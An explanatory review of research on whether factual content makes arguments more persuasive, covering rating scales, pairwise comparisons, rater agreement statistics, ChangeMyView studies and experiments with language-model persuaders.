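# How factual content in arguments affects human judgements of persuasiveness

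## Measuring persuasiveness and factual content

Persuasion researchers often ask whether an argument convinces more people when it contains more facts. They now study this in arguments written by people and by large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The answer depends a good deal on what the researchers count as convincing and as a fact.

Take two short arguments for the same policy (the figures are invented):

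> Residential streets should have a 20 mph limit. When the next town cut its limit from 30 mph to 20 mph, injuries on its residential streets fell from 120 a year to 84, and the average car journey took 40 seconds longer.

> Residential streets should have a 20 mph limit. Children play there, older people cross slowly, and a driver at low speed has time to stop. Sparing a neighbour a broken leg matters more than finishing an errand sooner.

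Saying that the argument with figures is more persuasive could mean that readers call it the more convincing of the two, that it shifts more readers towards the lower limit, or that more of its readers sign a petition. An argument can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another.

### Ratings, attitudes and behaviour

A persuasiveness rating is a person's judgement of how convincing an argument is, whether or not it changed that person's mind. Attitude change is the measured shift in a person's agreement with a statement after they encounter an argument. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of experiments on the topic, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) treat changes in belief, attitude and behaviour as direct evidence of persuasion and ratings as a proxy. They point out that a reader can rate a message as very persuasive without changing their stance.

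People can rate an argument as persuasive without changing their minds. A driver who opposes the 20 mph limit may grant that the injury figures are the best case anyone has made for it, and still oppose it because her own town has wider roads. A supporter may give the same high rating but already agree with the limit. A paid rater may also be guessing what would convince other people. Ratings still carry some information about attitudes. The meta-analysis *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* reports a correlation of 0.41 between the two, after correcting for measurement error.

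To measure attitude change, researchers need a control group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a language model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The effect is their average final agreement minus the average in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If the averages are 52 and 44, the effect is 8 percentage points. Without a control group, researchers can badly misjudge the effect. Noels and colleagues cite an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues in which 43.5% of people agreed with the thesis of a propaganda article after reading a version by GPT-3, an early language model. But 24.4% of people who had read nothing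 also agreed, so the article accounts for about 19 points.

Behaviour is harder to observe than attitudes, and it may not change with them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had language models urge UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted a signature only if the person entered a name and email address on a separate website and clicked through to the end. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that increased signing most. The effects on support for the petition and on signing it had a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in one experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in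 the other.

Those correlations are based on few data points. With 15 conditions, an observed correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.55, and with eight the range is wider. Comparing the strategies directly is more informative. The instruction to supply information about the issue ranked among the best of the eight for attitudes but last for signatures, with 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies.

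Part of the explanation may be that different people responded. Attitudes shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

### Rating scales and pairwise comparisons

With a rating scale, a reader sees one argument and rates how convincing it is, say from 1 to 7. The ratings are easy to average, but two readers who find an argument equally convincing may give it different scores. In a pairwise comparison, a reader sees two arguments and picks the more convincing one, so differences in how generously readers score don't affect the result.

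Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023), in *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, asked paid online workers to compare arguments in pairs because they thought judging each argument on its own would be too hard for them. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, wrote the arguments, which claimed that climate change is real and each used one of several styles. Ten workers judged each pair, shown side by side in random order. As a check, some pairs included a deliberately weak argument, and the researchers discarded the votes of anyone who failed more than a quarter of these checks.

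A long list of such votes becomes a ranking through the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item a positive score p and assumes that

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

If the argument with figures has a score of 3 and the argument without has a score of 1, the argument with figures should win with probability 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. In practice, the researchers start with the votes and look for the scores that make them most probable. Only the ratios between scores matter, since scores of 30 and 10 also give 0.75. A third argument with a score of 2 would lose to the argument with figures 60% of the time and beat the one without figures 67% of the time. The model therefore ranks all the arguments on a single scale, and it fits poorly if people tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

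The scores are also purely relative. One argument in a pair wins even if both are unconvincing, and 75% of readers could prefer the argument with figures without any of them changing their mind about speed limits. The scores depend on which votes are counted, too. Breum and colleagues based their main scores on pairs where at least 80% of the raters agreed, though they tried other cut-offs as well. This removes noise, but it tends to push the estimated probabilities away from one half, so the gaps between styles probably look wider than they would over all pairs.

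### How far raters agree

Suppose three raters each judge four pairs of arguments, and in each pair one argument includes figures and the other doesn't. The raters are unanimous on three pairs and split two to one on the fourth. Raw agreement is the share of rater pairings that gave the same answer, which is 1 for each unanimous pair and 1/3 for the split pair. The average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/3) / 4 = 0.833.

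Some of that agreement would arise by luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the argument with figures got 8 of the 12 votes, two raters who voted at random in those proportions would agree with probability (8/12)² + (4/12)² = 0.556. With raw agreement of 0.833, kappa is then (0.833 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556), or about 0.62. If the argument got 11 of the 12 votes with the same raw agreement, chance agreement would rise to 0.847 and kappa would fall to −0.09. A strong shared preference for facts can therefore produce a kappa that looks like disagreement. If the researchers instead record each vote as "left" or "right" and randomize the arguments' positions on the screen, chance agreement stays near one half, and the same votes give a kappa of about two thirds.

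Breum and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, which corresponds to 76% raw agreement if ratings are split evenly between two options. The conversion differs from case to case. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared a language model's verdicts with human ones and found 77% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.62 (Cohen's version, for two raters).

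The main finding of Dementaviciute and colleagues is that automated tests of persuasiveness can give consistent results and still measure different things. They ran nine published tests on the same fifteen language models, including one in which the model argues for a subjective claim and one in which it plays a con artist who asks for money. Eight of the nine tests gave stable results when the researchers split each test's items in half and compared the halves. But the rankings from those eight had an average correlation of only 0.25, and seven different models came first across the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of honest argument and in the bottom two on the three stable tests of manipulation, where it mostly declined the task.

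Most of these tests use a second language model as the audience, so they are weak evidence about human raters. However, many use tasks and outcome measures from human studies, and agreement among the five tests of honest argument was only 0.56. A preference for facts in one kind of task may therefore not carry over to another.

### Three ways to measure factual content

A factual claim is a statement that someone could check against evidence, whether it is true or false. It doesn't have to include figures. For example, the second speed-limit argument offers no figures as evidence, but its claim that "a driver at low speed has time to stop" can be checked.

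Researchers can vary factual content by instructing the writer. Breum and colleagues told Llama 2 to use "knowledge", which they define as exchanging ideas or factual information. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues included a prompt that asked for plenty of facts and evidence. Because participants are randomly assigned to versions, a difference in outcome must come from the instruction, but not necessarily from the facts, since the instruction may also alter tone or length. The instruction may also change the text very little. On a measure of textual similarity with a maximum of 1, Llama 2's knowledge arguments scored 0.95 against the arguments it wrote with no instruction about style, while the other styles scored between 0.60 and 0.77. The model apparently used knowledge by default. In the 2025 experiments, by contrast, one version of GPT-4o produced more than 25 claims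 per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others.

Researchers can label finished text without relying on the instruction used to produce it, and the method also works on arguments that weren't written for an experiment. Breum and colleagues ran their arguments through a classifier, a program trained to recognise kinds of language, and adjusted its scores for length so that longer texts did not automatically score higher. However, the label is as broad as the definition of knowledge behind it, so a text that exchanges ideas can count as knowledge even if it contains little that a fact-checker could check.

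The most direct way to measure factual content is to count claims. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract every checkable claim from the models' messages, 466,769 in all, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of human fact-checkers. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Another version of the paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), defines "information density" as the total number of checkable claims in a conversation, rather than the number per word.

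The number of claims in an argument can change separately from their density, relevance and accuracy. The speed-limit argument with figures makes three claims in 38 words. Padding it with pleasantries lowers the claims per word but leaves the count at three. Adding that the town has 212 streets and put up its first sign in 1934 raises the count to five but adds nothing relevant. If injuries really fell only to 110, the original argument would still make three claims, but only two would be accurate.

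Real data show the same divergence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI persuaders with ones that had to write messages of human length at human speed. The last column is approximate because it was calculated by multiplying the paper's averages.

| Condition | Claims per conversation | Words per message | Turns | Claims per 100 words |
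|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | 37 | 294 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| Constrained AI | 12 | 55 | 6.4 | 3.4 |

The constrained AI made more claims per sentence than the unconstrained AI but shifted attitudes by 4.2 percentage points less. From these two conditions alone, a researcher would conclude that facts help persuasion if they counted total claims, but hurt it if they measured claims per word. Accuracy is distinct from both the number and the density of claims. Across 13 conditions, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

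### Confounds

A confound is something that varies with factual content and whose effect can be mistaken for that of the facts. Length is an obvious example, because adding facts takes more words, and if readers find longer arguments more persuasive, the facts can seem to be the reason. The comparison in the table has this problem, since the constraint changed length, speed and number of claims together. When the same researchers included the numbers of words and claims in one statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion, which is some evidence that length alone doesn't explain the result. However, holding length fixed can also remove part of the extra facts' effect.

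Differences in fluency can bias measurements of how much facts add to an argument's persuasiveness. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Shin and colleagues in which ChatGPT reworded consumer complaints to make them clearer and more professional, and evaluators became more likely to offer compensation. A study will overstate the effect of facts if the factual version of an argument is also better written, and understate it if the figures make that version harder to read.

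A rater's prior opinion limits how much their attitude can change. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, AI's lead was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to increase their agreement. A sample full of supporters could therefore rate an argument highly and show almost no attitude change. Prior opinion is most likely to distort pairwise comparisons when the two arguments take opposite sides, since raters may simply vote for the side they already support.

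Results can also depend on the topic. Breum and colleagues used only climate change, where the evidence is plentiful and lies heavily on one side. People who find factual arguments persuasive on climate change may not find them as persuasive on assisted dying, where much of the dispute is about values. The 2025 experiments covered 707 political issues, which makes their average less dependent on any single one. But people change their minds more easily on some topics than on others. Across ten policies in the 2026 study, AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. If the fact-heavy arguments in a collection are mostly about the topics on which people are most easily persuaded, facts will seem more persuasive than they are.

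## Ratings and recorded changes of mind for human-written arguments

People who compare two human-written arguments often say they chose the one with more facts, details or reasons. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions, replies that convey information also seem more likely to change the poster's mind. But both findings rely on categories much broader than checkable claims, and people who write more factual arguments may also write better ones in other ways.

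### Comparing arguments from debate websites

For *Which argument is more convincing?* (2016), Habernal and Gurevych took arguments from two websites where the public debates questions such as whether schools should make physical education compulsory. From each side of 16 debates, they sampled 25 to 35 arguments of 10 to 110 words and paired each argument with every other on the same side, which gave 16,927 pairs. Five paid online workers judged each pair. Each worker could choose either argument or call a tie, and had to give a reason in 30 to 140 characters. About 3,900 workers took part.

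Both arguments in a pair took the same side, which limits the influence of prior opinions. Of the workers, 66% reported no view on the question, 20% agreed with the arguments' side and 14% opposed it.

Workers were told to be objective and not to judge whether the arguments were true, so a worker who doubted a statistic was supposed to set that doubt aside. The instruction to be objective may also have made some workers reluctant to credit moral or emotional appeals, in which case the ratings would overstate how much people favour facts in ordinary reading.

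One badly spelled argument for compulsory physical education included the claim that 112,000 people had died so far in 2011 because of a lack of physical activity. In one pair, five workers compared it with an argument that some children, especially rich ones, don't understand anything else. Of the four who chose the argument with the figure, one praised its statistics, two mentioned its point about health, and one disliked the other argument's harsh tone. The fifth called a tie, saying that neither argument cited evidence, so the workers disagreed about whether a number without a source counts as evidence.

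In another pairing, the argument about deaths, which included a figure, lost to one with no figures. The winning argument was that physical education keeps children fit, that lazy people get sick, and that exercise improves teamwork. One worker explained that it gave more reasons and more detail, while the argument about deaths "only has one fact". Another stopped reading at the spelling "cuhz". A fact-checker would probably find at least three checkable claims in each argument, so the first worker was counting something else, perhaps only numbers.

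Individual votes were noisy but fairly consistent when combined. Habernal and Gurevych combined the five votes on each pair with a program that gives more weight to workers who seem reliable. They then checked whether the results formed cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. After they set aside ties and the least certain results, an average of about 400 pairs per topic remained, and they had to drop about 35 of those to remove all the cycles. This is reasonable support for placing arguments on a single scale, as the Bradley–Terry model does. The written reasons are useful for working out what that scale measures, because the votes alone don't show it.

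### The reasons workers gave

Habernal and Gurevych first read 200 of the reasons. Many workers said that the better argument gave examples, actual reasons or facts, and some mentioned an outside source. Others praised its logic, its attention to both viewpoints or its moral basis, or complained that the losing argument made no sense.

Habernal and Gurevych (2016) sorted the reasons more systematically in a follow-up paper, *What makes a convincing argument?* A program split the workers' explanations into about 70,000 short statements, each about one of the two arguments. The researchers developed a set of labels from the statements rather than from a theory of good argument. A new group of 776 workers then labelled 26,000 statements by answering a series of increasingly specific questions. Five workers labelled each statement, and they saw only the statements, not the arguments.

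The researchers removed about 10,000 statements that explained nothing, were too specific to the topic, seemed to describe the wrong argument, or contradicted a judgement of the same argument in another pair. The remaining statements left 9,111 pairs of arguments with one or more of 17 labels each. To check the labels, they showed workers some of the original pairs, each with its true set of labels and a partly altered set. Workers picked the true set 82% of the time, so the labels describe the arguments fairly well even though the people who assigned them hadn't read the arguments.

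One label dominated. It covered any statement that the winning argument had more details, information, facts, examples or reasons, or that it reasoned better, went deeper or was more specific. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, give counts for 736 of the pairs, chosen because experts had also rated both arguments. The most common labels were these (a pair can have several):

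| Reason given for the choice | Pairs | Share of 736 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner has more details, facts or examples, or better reasoning | 536 | 73% |
| Loser has no credible evidence or no facts | 115 | 16% |
| Winner is clear or well written | 86 | 12% |
| Winner is objective or discusses other views | 79 | 11% |
| Winner is more credible or confident | 68 | 9% |
| Loser is only an opinion or a rant | 64 | 9% |
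| Loser has language problems, or uses humour or sarcasm | 55 | 7% |

The label in the first row covers reasons as well as facts, so 73% is not the share of choices based on facts. It would apply both to a worker who wrote "A gives three good reasons" and to one who wrote "A cites a study". The second label is narrower, but it only covers complaints that facts or evidence were missing. Taken together, the two labels imply that somebody mentioned facts or evidence in between 16% and 88% of pairs. The upper figure assumes that every statement behind the first label was about facts and that the two labels never applied to the same pair.

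Facts can also influence workers' choices without appearing in the reasons they give. In a debate about whether the common good matters more than personal pursuits, one argument included Thomas Edison, George Washington and Martin Luther King as examples of people whose work for others changed the world. The other argument was that it is better to give than to receive. Workers preferred the argument with the names, and called it more credible and better thought through. The scheme has separate labels for those reasons, but the examples may well have made the argument seem credible.

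The losing arguments were often weak. Habernal and Gurevych looked at 3,710 pairs in which the losing argument had exactly one flaw label. The loser was off-topic, nonsense or not really an argument in 45% of them, flawed in its reasoning or factual support in 32%, and flawed in its language or presentation in 23%. A factual argument can beat a rant more easily than a well-made moral argument, and the totals don't separate the two cases.

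A bigger limitation is that the counts describe people's explanations rather than how often the more factual argument won. Measuring that would require counting the claims in both arguments of every pair, including pairs in which the more factual argument lost and nobody mentioned its facts. People may also not know why they preferred an argument. A worker who liked an argument's tone might write that it had more facts, because that reason sounds respectable and fits easily into 140 characters. There is good evidence that people consider facts and detail a proper basis for choosing between arguments, but weaker evidence that facts caused their choices.

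### How ChangeMyView records a changed mind

On ChangeMyView, the person judging an argument holds the opinion it challenges. A user posts a view and the reasoning behind it, and anyone with a Reddit account can reply. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with a delta (Δ), and a bot records the award. Researchers can then compare the replies that earned a delta with those that didn't.

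Monti, Aiello and colleagues (2022), in *The language of opinion change on social media*, studied 46,046 posts on social and political issues. Of the about 3.7 million comments on those posts, 38,165, or roughly 1%, earned a delta. Because posts attract many comments, 44% of them had at least one comment that earned a delta.

A delta is a more direct measure of attitude change than a rating, because it comes from the person whose view was being challenged. It is still a crude self-report that doesn't record the size of the change, so a small concession and a complete reversal can both count as one delta. Without a control group, we also can't tell who would have softened their view anyway after writing it out and thinking it over for a day. And since posters award deltas in public, some may do so partly out of courtesy.

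The posters are also an unusual group. The forum asks them to come with an open mind, and people who don't want to be argued with have little reason to post. Even within this group, attitude seems to matter. Monti and colleagues found that posts whose authors later awarded a delta were 46% more likely to contain words of appreciation or respect, such as thanks in advance for help. If people who like to be challenged also respond unusually well to information, results from the forum will overstate the effect of information on other people.

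### Knowledge and the other social dimensions

Monti and colleagues studied the social purposes of successful replies, such as teaching the poster something or expressing sympathy. They used nine "social dimensions" that earlier researchers had compiled from the social sciences. One of these is knowledge, in much the same broad sense that Breum and colleagues later used to prompt a language model.

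To identify which dimensions each comment conveyed, Monti and colleagues used classifiers that other researchers had trained on about 9,000 hand-labelled sentences. For each dimension, a classifier scored every sentence in the comment, and the comment received its highest sentence score. The team counted a comment as conveying a dimension if its score was in the top 15%.

Taking the highest-scoring sentence creates a problem with length. A reply with 30 sentences has more chances to include one that sounds informative than a reply with three, so if long replies also win more deltas, knowledge would appear to help even if it did nothing. Monti and colleagues therefore gave each comment a weight. If z is the number of standard deviations by which a comment is longer than the average comment with the same dimension, then

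weight = 1 / (1 + z) if z is zero or more

weight = 2 − 1 / (1 − z) if z is negative

A comment of average length has a weight of 1, one a standard deviation longer has a weight of 0.5, and one a standard deviation shorter has a weight of 1.5. This correction may be too strong for studying the effect of facts, because a long, informative reply can count half as much as one of average length.

The main result is an odds ratio. If p₁ is the share of successful replies that convey a dimension and p₀ is the share of unsuccessful replies that do, then

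odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

A ratio of 1 means that a dimension is equally common in both groups. Knowledge had the highest ratio, at 2.19, followed by similarity at 1.80 and trust at 1.65. Comments that conveyed none of the dimensions had a ratio of 0.23.

Even with an odds ratio of 2.19, most replies that convey knowledge fail, because only about 1% of all replies earn a delta. If 15% of unsuccessful replies convey knowledge, this ratio implies that about 28% of successful replies do. A reply that conveys knowledge would then have a roughly 1.9% chance of earning a delta, compared with 0.9% for other replies. The length weights change the real figures somewhat.

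Monti and colleagues also fitted regressions that include all the dimensions together. The version below adjusts for positive and negative sentiment and for whether the two users had taken part in the same political forums.

| Dimension | What it covers | Odds ratio for a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Exchanging ideas or information | 1.22 |
| Trust | Willingness to rely on another's actions or judgement | 1.14 |
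| Similarity | Shared interests, motives or outlook | 1.11 |
| Support | Emotional or practical help | 1.10 |
| Power | Power over another's behaviour and outcomes | 1.10 |
| Identity | Belonging to the same group | 1.09 |
| Conflict | Contrasting or diverging views | 1.02 |
| Status | Appreciation, gratitude or admiration | 0.94 |
| Fun | Leisure, laughter and joy | dropped (no significant association) |

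Knowledge still ranks first, but its ratio of 1.22 looks much smaller than 2.19. Some of the drop is expected because the regression holds the other dimensions fixed, and a single reply can convey several of them. The scale probably differs too. The regression's baseline odds, 0.010, match the overall share of comments with deltas, which suggests that the researchers standardized the variables. If so, 1.22 is the ratio for a one-standard-deviation increase in knowledge rather than for having any knowledge, and the two results are closer than they look.

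The result held when the researchers added length to the regression, so length alone doesn't seem to explain it. However, the dimensions don't predict individual outcomes well. The regression in the table had a pseudo-R² of 0.023, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Pseudo-R² tends to be low when success is rare, but Monti and colleagues also say that the dimensions alone can't predict which comment will earn a delta. Other influences they list include the commenter's reputation, the quality of the argument and the topic.

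It also isn't clear how much of what the classifier scores as "knowledge" consists of factual claims. High-scoring comments include a remark that people pay for Britain's National Health Service through their taxes, a claim that door levers fail more often because they need springs, and an appeal to the history of vaccination. All three can be checked to some degree, but none includes a figure. The researchers say that the classifier also gives high scores to logical reasoning and to debatable opinions based on observation. A reply with one good explanation could therefore score as highly as one with ten statistics, so the odds ratio is little evidence of whether adding more claims would help.

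Knowledge was most effective in reply to posts that plainly stated an opinion, and less effective when the post itself strongly conveyed one of the dimensions. In reply to posts about power, it was 12% less effective than chance pairing would predict. Monti and colleagues speculate that posters who express a strong intent may be more committed to their conclusion and so harder to persuade. That would be consistent with information helping mostly when a person holds a view because they haven't heard a particular fact or argument, but the data can't confirm this.

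*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) applied the same classifiers to 13,504 posts and 864,890 comments, all written before 2016, and found a similar pattern. Successful replies had 1.84 times the odds of conveying knowledge and 1.58 times the odds of conveying similarity. Knowledge again worked especially well in reply to posts that conveyed no particular dimension. Replies without any dimension were about 40% less likely to succeed, compared with 77% in the earlier study.

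The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because they use the same forum, classifiers and length correction, and probably many of the same posts. They do count success differently. When a user earned a delta, Dönmez and Falenska also counted that user's earlier comments in the same thread as successful. Knowledge still comes first under this rule, which is some evidence that the finding doesn't depend on how one assigns the deltas.

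In both studies, the ratio for similarity is not far below that for knowledge. Typically, a commenter says they are glad to agree on something or mentions a similar experience. This may make the poster more willing to listen. It may also suggest that the two people were already close, in which case a small concession would be enough for a delta. A preference for facts doesn't rule out such signals, since one reply can contain both.

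### Replies to the same post

The studies of social dimensions compare replies across thousands of discussions. Monti and colleagues argue that their setting resembles an experiment in some respects, because posters can't choose who answers them and know the commenters almost entirely through their text. But commenters choose which posts to answer. Someone who knows a lot about housing will tend to answer posts about housing, and will tend to give more information and perhaps judge better which point to attack. Differences in topic may also distort the comparison.

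Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, remove part of this problem by comparing replies to the same post. They paired each direct reply that earned a delta without further discussion with a randomly chosen direct reply that failed to persuade the same poster. This gave 3,016 pairs from 2,262 posts. The poster, the topic and the original opinion are identical within a pair, so they can't explain why one reply succeeded. The repliers' skill could still explain it, because different people wrote the two replies.

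The study mainly tested whether language models react to arguments as people do, but it also reports how the human posters reacted. A language model, GPT-5.1, labelled each reply for three modes of persuasion. Appeals to logic (logos) include facts, statistics and examples as well as reasoning. Appeals to emotion (pathos) include fear, sympathy and moral concern. Appeals to credibility (ethos) rest on personal experience, expertise or an authoritative source. To check the model's labels, two human annotators labelled 100 replies. Their labels agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.66, and with the model's at 0.57 and 0.74.

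By design, half of the replies in the data succeeded, so the baseline success rate is 50%. Replies that used all three modes (logic, emotion and credibility) succeeded 57% of the time. The rate was 42% for replies that used only emotion, 31% for only credibility, and 43% for emotion and credibility without logic. In general, replies with several modes did better than replies with one.

These figures are weak evidence that logic is what makes an argument work, because hardly any replies lacked it. About 97% of the replies appealed to logic in some way, and 41% used nothing else. Only 1.0% of replies (about 60) used emotion alone, and 0.2% (about 13) used credibility alone. With samples that small, the 42% for emotion alone is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 54%, and the 31% for credibility alone with anything from about 13% to 58%. The estimate of 57% for all three modes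 is much firmer because it rests on about 900 replies.

The labels also divide factual content awkwardly. A reply that cites a medical journal may count as an appeal to credibility because of the source and as an appeal to logic because of the finding. Chen and colleagues found that appeals to credibility did poorly alone but helped when they accompanied other modes. That benefit could come partly from giving a source for a factual claim, but it could equally come from the writer's personal experience of the topic.

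Length is another possible explanation, since using all three modes takes more words and the success rates aren't adjusted for length. In a separate regression on nine features of the post and reply, length had the strongest positive association with success (odds ratio 1.46). The odds ratios were 1.16 for including an external link, 1.15 for using vocabulary that the original post hadn't used, and 1.07 for confident wording such as "certainly".

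The result for links is probably the most direct evidence from the forum that sources help, since the regression controls for length and a link usually points to something outside the argument. But the association is modest, and a larger analysis of 40 textual features found no significant association between success and either the number of links or the number of examples. Many of those features overlap (for instance, the number of links and the number of links per word), so the analysis may have divided a real association among several of them. Even if the association is real, the links may not be the cause, because writers who take the trouble to find a source may also do other things well.

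A reply could be counted as unsuccessful even if it started an exchange in which the poster gave the delta three messages later. Posters might be especially likely to ask for a source before conceding when a reply makes detailed factual claims. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the mislabelling in general, and if it affects factual replies more than others, their data would understate how well those replies do.

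Chen and colleagues classified 45% of the forum posts as mainly judgements of value, 27% as proposals about what people or governments should do, and 28% as claims of fact. Information therefore seems relevant even where the central disagreement isn't about facts. For example, someone may think a policy is unjust partly because of what they believe it does.

### Raters and replies that had already worked

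Dönmez and Falenska also asked outside raters to judge replies that had earned a delta, so the ratings can be compared with recorded changes of mind. For each of 100 posts, three paid raters saw two replies: a human reply that had changed the poster's view, and one by GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Each rater chose the reply they thought was more likely to change the poster's mind.

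In 83 of the 100 cases, most raters chose the model's reply, even though the models in the study had about 47% lower odds of conveying knowledge than successful human commenters. The preference was about as strong when the human reply conveyed knowledge as when it conveyed trust. At least in this comparison, whatever raters liked about the model's replies outweighed any general preference for information.

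The test shows that raters can strongly prefer an argument with no record of persuading anyone to one that is known to have persuaded the original poster. The raters weren't necessarily wrong, because the original posters never saw the model's replies, and some might have found them more convincing than the ones they rewarded. The test is also small, with 25 pairs for each combination of dimensions, and the model's replies may have been more polished.

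The raters' own opinions appear to have influenced their judgements. In 42 of the cases, most raters agreed with one of the two replies but not the other, and in 37 of those they chose the reply they agreed with as more likely to change the poster's mind. The poster had started from the opposite view, so a reply the raters agreed with could still have failed to persuade the poster, though the raters may have been right to use their own reaction as a guide.

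## Ratings of model-written arguments

On ChangeMyView, informative and uninformative replies usually come from different people, who may also differ in how well they write. Language models remove that problem, since a researcher can ask the same model for a factual argument, a flattering one and an angry one. Raters who compared such arguments about climate change strongly preferred those the model wrote when told to be logical and factual. But the arguments also differed in many other ways, so the facts may not be the reason for the preference.

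### Climate arguments in different styles

Breum and colleagues had two copies of Llama-2-70B-chat hold a short exchange. One played a sceptic and opened by calling climate change a hoax. The other made one attempt to change the sceptic's mind. The sceptic replied to the argument, then answered yes or no to whether it was now convinced that climate change is real and caused by people, and explained why.

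The researchers either gave the persuader no further instruction (the baseline) or told it to write in one of nine styles, which match the social dimensions that Monti and colleagues studied on ChangeMyView. They set the sceptic to one of three levels of stubbornness and ran 100 conversations for each combination of style and stubbornness, about 3,000 in total.

Human raters then compared the arguments in pairs. The researchers left out the power style because a classifier found no significant difference between its arguments and the baseline's. The other eight styles and the baseline can be paired in 36 ways. For each pairing, the researchers picked five pairs of arguments and showed each pair to ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Workers needed at least 5,000 completed tasks and an acceptance rate of 95%, and they earned $0.40 per judgement.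 They saw the arguments as images, which made it harder to use a program to do the task.

After removing 16 workers who didn't meet the quality standards, the researchers had 2,016 judgements. The design should have produced only 1,800 (36 combinations of styles × 5 pairs of arguments × 10 raters), so the total may include some of the check pairs, or some pairs may have had more than ten raters. Either way, each combination got roughly 50 votes on just five pairs.

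The table compares the raters' ranking with the results for the moderately stubborn sceptic.

| Style | What the prompt asked for | Model sceptic | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Logic, facts, and teaching about the dangers of climate change | Fourth | First, by a wide margin |
| Trust | Honesty, and willingness to rely on the listener's judgement | Convinced in over half of conversations | Upper group |
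| Status | Admiration and respect for the listener | Convinced in about 40% | Upper group |
| Support | Sympathy and encouragement | Convinced in over half | Upper group, but less effective than with the sceptic |
| Fun | Wit and playfulness | Below knowledge | Lower group |
| Similarity | Shared interests and outlook | Below knowledge | Lower group |
| Identity | Community and belonging | Below the baseline | Lower group |
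| Conflict | Anger and strong disagreement | Below the baseline | Lower group |
| Power | Authority and confidence | Close to the baseline | Not rated |

Among the human raters, knowledge had a Bradley–Terry score well above the runner-up's. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers varied their 80% agreement cut-off between 50% and 90%. Trust rose somewhat as the cut-off increased, and the baseline fell.

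Knowledge-based arguments did less well with the sceptic, especially at its most stubborn setting. All styles did worse at that setting, where the sceptic was persuaded, on average, only about 14% as often as at the softest. Breum and colleagues conclude that people have a disproportionate preference for knowledge-based arguments compared with the model, and they kept this finding in the version they published in 2024.

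But the two rankings come from different tasks. The persuader addressed the sceptic directly and the sceptic reported on its own opinion, while the workers compared two texts as onlookers. This difference could easily affect the results for trust and status, where the prompts had the model praise the sceptic or promise to rely on its judgement, because an onlooker has little reason to feel flattered. It's also unclear what a "yes" from a model playing the sceptic means, since the model may simply have agreed because the persuader was friendly.

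### What else could explain the preference for knowledge

Besides facts, the knowledge prompt called for logic, insights and teaching the reader about the dangers of climate change. A warning about floods can frighten people as well as inform them, and a logical explanation can convince without figures. The other prompts called for things like jokes, anger or sympathy, and none mentioned evidence. Raters may have preferred the knowledge arguments partly because they suited the subject. A moral argument or a personal story would have been a stronger alternative than a joke, but the prompts included neither.

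The baseline is a fairer comparison because its prompt didn't push the model towards an odd tone. But its arguments were nearly the same as the knowledge arguments (a similarity of 0.95). The knowledge prompt did have some effect, since the classifier found a significant difference in how strongly the two sets conveyed knowledge. Breum and colleagues suggest that the baseline did better with people than with the sceptic because it resembled the knowledge arguments. If so, the ranking may mostly reflect raters' preference for Llama 2's usual explanatory style. Only five pairs directly compared knowledge with the baseline, which is too few to tell how much the extra information added.

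The selection of arguments may also have favoured knowledge, because workers only saw arguments that had convinced the sceptic. Against the moderately stubborn sceptic, more than half of the trust arguments succeeded, but fewer than about 40% of the knowledge arguments did. If the sceptic tends to accept the better arguments in any style, workers would have compared, for example, the best 30% of knowledge arguments with the best 55% of trust arguments. That would give knowledge an advantage unrelated to facts. However, selection probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same reasoning implies an even bigger advantage for identity and conflict arguments, which convinced the sceptic least often, and workers still ranked those low.

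Length is harder to rule out. The styles that did best with the sceptic tended to produce longer arguments, and within each style the successful arguments were slightly longer than the unsuccessful ones. The human ranking is not adjusted for length. There is evidence that length matters a great deal, at least when models are the judges. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) had language models compare thousands of model-written arguments on five policies. In the main version of the experiment, length alone accounted for 48% to 63% of the variation in the arguments' scores, depending on the policy.

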